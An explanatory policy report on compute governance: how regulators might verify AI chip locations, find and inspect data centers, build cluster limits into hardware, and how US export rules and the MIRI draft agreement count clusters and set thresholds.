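Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur messages a chip and gets a reply 8 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 8 × 300 ÷ 2, or 1,200 kilometres away. It is probably within 800 kilometres, because light is about a third slower in fibre. The chip isn't in Guangzhou, in southern China, because that is about 2,500 kilometres away and a reply would take at least 17 milliseconds.

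A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location because busy networks add delay. A chip in the next street could take 30 milliseconds to answer, and an inspector would have to repeat the test or visit. Using servers in several cities can narrow down the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance for each server. These tests locate the key rather than the chip, which is why Scher and Thiergart call protecting the key the main security issue.

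The method suits export rules because those rules depend on which country a chip is in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that honest owners could also use it to show that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers. But it is much too coarse to define a cluster. To tell apart two buildings 100 metres from each other, the timing would have to be accurate to less than a millionth of a second, and the result still would not show whether a cable joined them.

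Companies and lawmakers disagree about whether location checks are ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements in one bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist, says NVIDIA staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already work on H100s. A prototype can show that the measurement is possible, but the checks might still be unreliable on millions of chips whose owners might want them to fail.

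### Finding data centers by size

MIRI's draft agreement would bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility, but MIRI expects smaller clusters to be much harder to find. The last column shows the maximum power of the chips alone, at 700 watts per H100.

| H100-equivalents | How hard to find, according to MIRI | Power of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy: the building and its power use are hard to hide | 70 MW |
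| 10,000 | Probably within reach of intelligence services | 7 MW |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 700 kW |
| Below 100 | May be quite difficult | Below 70 kW |
| 16 | Challenging | 11 kW |

Eleven kilowatts is about what a fast home charger for an electric car uses. Satellites and electricity meters are little help at that size, so MIRI would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build data centers.

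It also considers doing the work in stages. Owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have ten days to declare and centralise them, and owners of more than 10,000 would have another 30 days. This would give inspectors time to improve their methods, but also give owners of smaller clusters time to hide them.

Even when a site is easy to find, its power use gives only a rough idea of its computing capacity. An analyst who assumed that Huawei's Horinger campus used the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its capacity about fourfold.

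Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat, but that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study has measured how often such a test would raise a false alarm. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated.

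The best evidence for a limit on rented computing power is the cloud company's billing data. Ansari considers this data usable today, although it leaves out chips that a developer owns. Limits on training runs need the most intrusive evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could repeat part of a declared job and compare the results, but this would require a data center that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's work.

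### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors can't count every chip in every data center, and nuclear inspectors never checked every missile either. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts had to let them count its warheads. Since the hosts didn't know which missile the inspectors would choose, they risked being caught if they gave a false figure for any of them.

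The same method could test declarations about data centers. Suppose a country declares 200 sites, and inspectors visit 18 of them, chosen at random. If they always recognise a false declaration when they see one, their chances are:

| False declarations among the 200 | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | More than 99% |

If five sites remain false and inspectors draw a new sample each year, their chance of finding at least one rises to 91% over five years. Eighteen visits are likely to expose widespread cheating but unlikely to find a single false site. Because some sites can hold far more chips than others, inspectors could also make each site's chance of selection proportional to its declared TPP.

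Sampling works inside a building too. If a site declares 100,000 H100s, inspectors could pick 300 serial numbers from its list and ask to see those chips. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, the chance that all 300 would turn up is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if the inspectors find all 300, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are missing. The size of the site hardly affects this result.

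But 1% of 100,000 H100s is 1,000, which is more than the 758 in the US limit on remote access and over 60 times MIRI's limit for an undeclared cluster. Inspectors would have to check about 17,000 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing that 16 were missing. A rule meant to catch clusters of 16 chips can tolerate little error in the count, so its inspectors would need cameras and seals to keep track of chips between visits.

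Sampling declared sites also cannot detect sites missing from the declaration. Auditors deal with this by sampling from a different list. Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random from a manufacturer's production records and ask to see each chip, wherever it is. If nobody can show them a chip, it may be in an undeclared cluster, or its owner may have thrown it away without reporting it.

These checks work only if owners don't know too far ahead when inspectors will come. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises a US bill for mentioning "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

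### Building the cluster limit into the chip

All these methods check a cluster after someone has built it. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed limiting a cluster's size in advance with a "fixed set", in which each chip could communicate at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. Before opening a fast link, a chip would check the other chip's cryptographic identity. If the other chip was not in the group, the two could exchange data only slowly.

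The size of the largest fast cluster would then be a property of the hardware:

maximum TPP of a cluster = TPP per chip × number of chips in the set

A set of 16 H100s would have a TPP of 253,440, exactly MIRI's limit. A set of 168 chips with a TPP of 1,500 each would have 252,000, just under the limit. An exporter could classify the set from its specifications, as it classifies a single chip today, without knowing what else the buyer owns. A customer who bought 1,000 such sets would have 1,000 small clusters instead of one large one. Limiting each set's TPP would therefore close much of the gap that a per-chip limit leaves for weaker chips.

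A fixed set would not close the whole gap, because it can't rule out that two sets are slowly contributing to the same model. Participants in the Covenant-72B run needed an average of only about 25 megabits per second to send their updates, so the limit on the slow links between sets matters as much as the size of the set.

The extra circuits may take up little of the chip. Ansari describes a design for a related purpose, metering a chip's use, whose security circuits would occupy less than 1% of an H100's area. Other designs pass all of a chip's traffic through a separate security processor, and nobody has established how much that would slow the chip down.

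The burden on customers could be larger. If 5% of the chips in a set of 256 failed each year, the owner would need approval to add about 13 replacements annually. A company could not expand its cluster just by buying more chips. Used chips would also be worth less if they worked at full speed only with the other chips in their original set. Large developers with permission to train leading models would need much bigger sets or an exemption.

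Governments could offer looser export limits in return for security features on chips. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed exempting chips with agreed security features from new export restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggested a version for the AI Diffusion Rule. In less trusted countries, a buyer's yearly allowance would have fallen from about 1,700 H100-equivalents to about 200 H100s, the level at which a single shipment needed advance notice. Buyers could still have had the rest if the additional chips were certified as secure.

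Existing chips are a bigger problem than cost. Their makers did not design them to block fast links to outside chips, and nobody can add circuits to finished silicon. Ansari cites an estimate that security mechanisms built into chips would take leading firms 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Meanwhile, companies will sell millions more chips without them. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in less than two years and fit it to chips already in use, but inspectors would first have to find those chips.

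In an April 2026 survey of the field, Ansari still placed enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of 20 mechanisms. Fixed sets are a proposal, but location checks are close to becoming law.

### Chip tracking in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. The text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be a location signal, an on-site audit or a legal statement from the company. A signed statement is much weaker evidence than a measured delay, so the law's effect would depend largely on that choice.

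Checking would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) estimated that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Manufacturers and owners would bear most of the expense.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill on March 26, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government 2026, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*). In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the defense bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text that House leaders released on December 8 would give businesses new duties to track their chips, and the House could vote within days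 (Shepardson and Freifeld 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate.

A second bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay people who report violations 10 to 30% of the fines collected. It passed the Senate on May 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds’ bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*, and went to the House. The bureau would have to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days, according to Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*.

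Insiders can supply evidence that instruments can't. A technician may know that two buildings share a training run, or that ten customers are actually one company. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs to be effective for many kinds of claims. But a regulator can't infer much from a lack of reports, especially in a country where reporting to a foreign government is dangerous.

### Would every computer have to be counted?

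Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to any attempt to govern AI by controlling compute. He argues that what people call AI is an application of distributed computing, the combined system of chips, networks, software and data on which most digital services run. Governing AI this way would therefore require controlling all distributed computing, which he considers impractical and a threat to freedom.

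A good deal of evidence supports the technical half of this argument. Gaming cards can train models, some ordinary Intel processors meet the performance tests for AI chips, and Covenant-72B's developers trained it over the internet. A rule that covered everything that could contribute to a training run would cover most computers.

A count can be useful without being complete. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing out of any controls, and a few firms make nearly all of the specialised chips that would still be covered. An office computer with a TPP of 50, which is more than many have, has about a three-hundredth of the capacity of an H100. A developer would need more than 3 million such computers to match 10,000 H100s, and organising them would be far harder than buying chips.

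This reply works well for chips like the H100, but less well for the 1,500-TPP chips that today's export rule does not cover. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 106,000 of these weaker chips, which one company could buy and install. To prevent that, a registry would have to include them, which would also bring in many gaming cards and ordinary server processors. Regulators could exempt owners of only a few chips from reporting, but sellers would still have to record who bought them.

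## What does each rule catch when applied to the same systems?

Officials with a perfect count of the chips can still reach opposite answers, because the rules add up different things. To compare five of the rules, suppose a Chinese company wants each of the first five systems below for its own building in China, and would buy the CloudMatrix 384 from Huawei and the others from American sellers. The sixth system belongs to a Japanese cloud company with three linked data centers in Japan, each using H100s to supply 5 million TPP to the same customer, which is headquartered in China.

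| System | Sum | Total TPP | H100-equivalents | 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DGX H100 server | 8 × 15,840 | 126,720 | 8 | 8 |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 × 40,000 | 2.88 million | 182 | 180 |
| One CloudMatrix 384 | 384 × 12,032 | 4.62 million | 292 | 289 |
| 100 servers with eight H20s each | 800 × 2,368 | 1.89 million | 120 | 118 |
| 1,000 small chips | 1,000 × 1,500 | 1.5 million | 95 | 94 |
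| Three linked data centers | 3 × 5 million | 15 million | 947 | 938 |

### Five tests

**The 2023 chip bands.** The H100, the Blackwell chip and Huawei's 910C all have a TPP above 4,800, which puts them in the strictest band. The H20 is just outside the bands, which the government left unchanged when it restricted the chip by letter in 2025. The small chip's TPP of 1,500 is below every band, but only if the seller puts each chip on its own card. On CSET's reading of the rule, a board with two of these chips would have a TPP of 3,000, and exporting it to China would require at least a notification if its density was 1.6 or more.

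**The supercomputer definition.** This requires 100 petaFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within a fixed space. A chip's TPP is its highest score in any number format, so its 64-bit speed can't be more than its TPP divided by 64, and its 32-bit speed can't be more than its TPP divided by 32. In trillions of operations per second, both thresholds therefore imply the same minimum:

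100,000 × 64 = 200,000 × 32 = 6.4 million TPP

The first five systems are all below 6.4 million, so none of them can be a supercomputer in export law. The ordinary processors in their servers add too little speed to change this. The three data centers are above 6.4 million, but their 947 H100s together reach only about 63 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit or ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so they would not qualify even if an official ignored the distance between the sites.

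**Executive Order 14110**, since revoked, set its cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second, or 100,000 petaFLOP/s. The fastest of the six systems reaches less than 1% of that in 16-bit arithmetic.

**MIRI's covered chip cluster** limit is 16 H100-equivalents. The DGX H100 is below it with 8, and the other systems are above it with between 95 and 947. Each of the three data centers is also well over the limit by itself, with about 316.

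The **12-million-TPP rule** catches only the three data centers together, and only because they are linked. Each site alone supplies 5 million TPP.

| System | Chip bands | Supercomputer | Executive order | MIRI draft | 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | Yes | Too small | Too small | Too small | Too small |
| GB200 NVL72 | Yes | Too small | Too small | Yes | Too small |
| CloudMatrix 384 | Out of scope | Too small | Too small | Yes | Too small |
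| 800 H20s | Too small | Too small | Too small | Yes | Too small and out of scope |
| 1,000 small chips | Too small | Too small | Too small | Yes | Too small and out of scope |
| Three linked data centers | Out of scope | Too small | Too small | Yes | Yes |

### Too small or out of scope?

"Out of scope" means that the rule would not apply no matter how large the system is. The 910C scores above the chip limit, but the bands determine which shipments need a licence, and a company in China can buy Huawei's machine without importing it. The bands don't cover the Japanese data centers because the Chinese customer only rents the chips. CSET explains that under the 2023 rules, sending an H100 to a country like Japan required a licence only if a company headquartered in China or another listed country was a party to the transaction.

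If each system were ten times larger, the data center rule would apply to the ten NVL72 racks, which total 28.8 million TPP. It would still not apply to the 8,000 H20s (18.9 million TPP) or the 10,000 small chips (15 million TPP), because it covers only controlled hardware. The rule would also not apply at any size if the Japanese company's customer were French or used the chips only for a recommender system.

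If the government lowered the threshold from 12 million to 1 million TPP, the rule would cover a single NVL72 but still not the 1,000 small chips. To cover those, the government would have to change which chips count.

### A measure that can be added

TPP suits an aggregate rule better than performance density, 64-bit speed or a count of machines, because it can be summed across chips and every AI chip has a TPP score.

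The drawback is that TPP also counts capacity the owner can't use. Suppose the 1,000 small chips have the 5-gigabyte links from the earlier step-time example, and so run at 8% utilisation instead of 40%. They would do about as much work on that training job as 19 H100s, but their owner would have to follow the rules for 95.

The version of MIRI's draft in Scher and colleagues' paper also covers any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Fourteen H20s have 1,344 gigabytes, so they would exceed this limit even though their combined TPP is only about that of two H100s. It would take 108 H20s to exceed the TPP limit. The memory limit therefore covers slow hardware that can hold a large model, but it would also require a small company that only wants to run an open model on two H20 servers to put them in a declared facility.

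### Links, owners and the word "or"

The Japanese company could get below 12 million TPP by disconnecting its three data centers from each other. Its customer might still train one model across all three, using a method that needs little communication between them. A rule based only on links would miss this, but a rule that added up all the compute one customer rents would catch it.

A rule based on customers alone would count three seemingly unrelated companies separately, even if each rented 5 million TPP at the linked sites and they secretly worked together. The table shows the largest total, in millions of TPP, that each kind of rule would compare with the threshold. It assumes that the link test adds up all customers from the listed countries.

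| Three sites, 5 million TPP each | Link test | Customer test | Either test ("or") | Both tests ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked, one customer | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Not linked, one customer | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Linked, three customers | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Not linked, three customers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With "and", either change is enough to avoid the threshold. With "or", the companies have to make both.

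Another provision of Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. Under the temporary criteria in the Federal Register text, a model counted only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the order's definition. A customer with 50,000 H100s would have been below the cluster threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, those chips reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days, but the cloud company would not have had to report the customer.

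In an exemption, "and" and "or" have the opposite effects from those they have in a restriction. The January 2026 policy on exports to China eases the review only for chips below its limits on both TPP *and* memory bandwidth, so a chip that exceeds either limit does not qualify for the easier review.

A test of common control also has to define whose chips are counted together. The AI Diffusion Rule did this, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. Certain approved companies could not place more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a list of close allies. They had to include the chips of all their parent companies and subsidiaries in the total, so a company could not avoid the limit by moving chips to a subsidiary. But the total included only chips in the strictest band, so H20s would not have counted.

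Each alternative test added with "or" brings in more companies that regulators have no reason to worry about. In the third row of the table, three customers that really are unrelated would face a limit because their supplier connected its buildings with a cable. Under the customer test, a conglomerate whose bank and car company each rent 7 million TPP would be over the threshold, even if the two had never shared a computer. Companies may also have to file paperwork to show that a rule does not apply to them. For example, the reports required for the American exemption in Malaysia and four other countries are due every month, according to Stan.

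### A margin below the level of concern

Companies design products and contracts to fit just under a limit, as NVIDIA did with the H20. Regulators therefore need to set the limit at a level they would accept from every owner, including owners who may be cooperating in secret. A rough formula is:

limit = level of concern ÷ (number of hidden groups × efficiency × improvement in algorithms before the next revision)

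Suppose regulators are worried about 1,000 H100-equivalents working on one model. They think five groups might cooperate without anyone noticing, at 90% efficiency, and they can revise the limit once a year. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third in that time, the limit should be:

1,000 ÷ (5 × 0.9 × 3) = 74 H100-equivalents

The 1,000 small chips, at 95, would be over this limit. But so would a university with ten DGX H100 servers, which has less than a tenth of the capacity that worries the regulators. The limit also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows well. With the fastest estimate that Barnett cites, a factor of 60 a year, the limit would be less than four H100s. A regulator who wanted to be safe under every estimate would end up monitoring very small companies.

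Better detection is one way to shrink the margin. If inspectors could be confident that no more than two groups were secretly cooperating, the limit could rise from 74 to 185.

### Changing the limit

More frequent revisions also reduce the margin, because algorithms have less time to improve between them. The Biden administration expected to update its chip rules every year, according to CSET. Executive Order 14110 allowed the Commerce Secretary to revise the technical conditions for reportable models whenever necessary. The November 2026 rule similarly allows the Secretary to add countries to the five that now need a licence, after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

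A fast procedure can be hard on companies that were following the old rule. The November rule took effect on the day of publication, with a 30-day grace period for certain shipments already in transit. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since then. The figure presumably includes Chinese business that the government wanted to stop, so it does not measure the harm to everyone else.

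Speed also leaves less time to find mistakes. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, called the AI Diffusion Rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that the government had written it without formally consulting the industry. It also rejected the government's claim that the rule would not affect most AI technology. SIA represents companies that would have lost sales, but those companies also know which ordinary products are close to a limit. The bureau's rules for AI chips turned out to cover some general-purpose processors, which is the kind of mistake that consultation can catch.

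Lowering a limit is harder than raising it. The old supercomputer limits rose repeatedly, which freed companies from needing licences. An AI limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, and some owners would then be over it without having bought anything. If MIRI's limit fell from 16 H100s to eight, an owner of 12 would have to sell some, move them to a declared facility or break the rule. A published schedule would help owners plan, and regulators could keep emergency cuts for cases where waiting was dangerous. However, anyone could also use the schedule to work out how long they could use a cluster before it came under monitoring.

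### A cheap test and a strict one

A chip test is easy to apply, but an aggregate test requires finding out who owns, rents or links the chips. A regulator can apply the chip test to every sale and investigate in detail only when the total is large.

US rules have combined a chip test with an aggregate test before. The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for each buyer and the November 2026 limit on data centers both applied only to chips that were already controlled, so buyers of weaker chips were never subject to the aggregate test.

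One solution is to set two chip limits. The existing bands would still decide which sales need a licence, while a much lower floor, perhaps 500 TPP, would decide which chips count towards a total. Suppose the limit on the total were 1 million TPP for one site, one group of linked sites or one ultimate parent. The buyer of H20s would exceed it with the 423rd chip, and the buyer of small chips with the 667th. The DGX H100 would need a licence because of its chips, but nobody would have to investigate linked sites or affiliated companies if the buyer owned nothing else. The CloudMatrix 384 would count only if China applied the rule too.

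A distributor with 10,000 customers would check each product once and keep a running total of TPP for each customer. If 50 customers came near 1 million TPP, only their networks and parent companies would need a closer look. A buyer could try to avoid this by ordering through several subsidiaries, so the regulator would also have to compare records from different sellers and check some smaller customers at random.

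Designers could make chips just below the floor as well, but using them would be expensive. If every chip has a full-speed link, a cluster of chips with a TPP of 1,500 would cost about 6 times as much as one built from B300s, and a cluster of chips with a TPP of 499 about 16 times as much, according to the earlier calculation based on IFP's cost shares. Sellers would have to keep records of many gaming cards and server processors, as they would with a registry of small chips.
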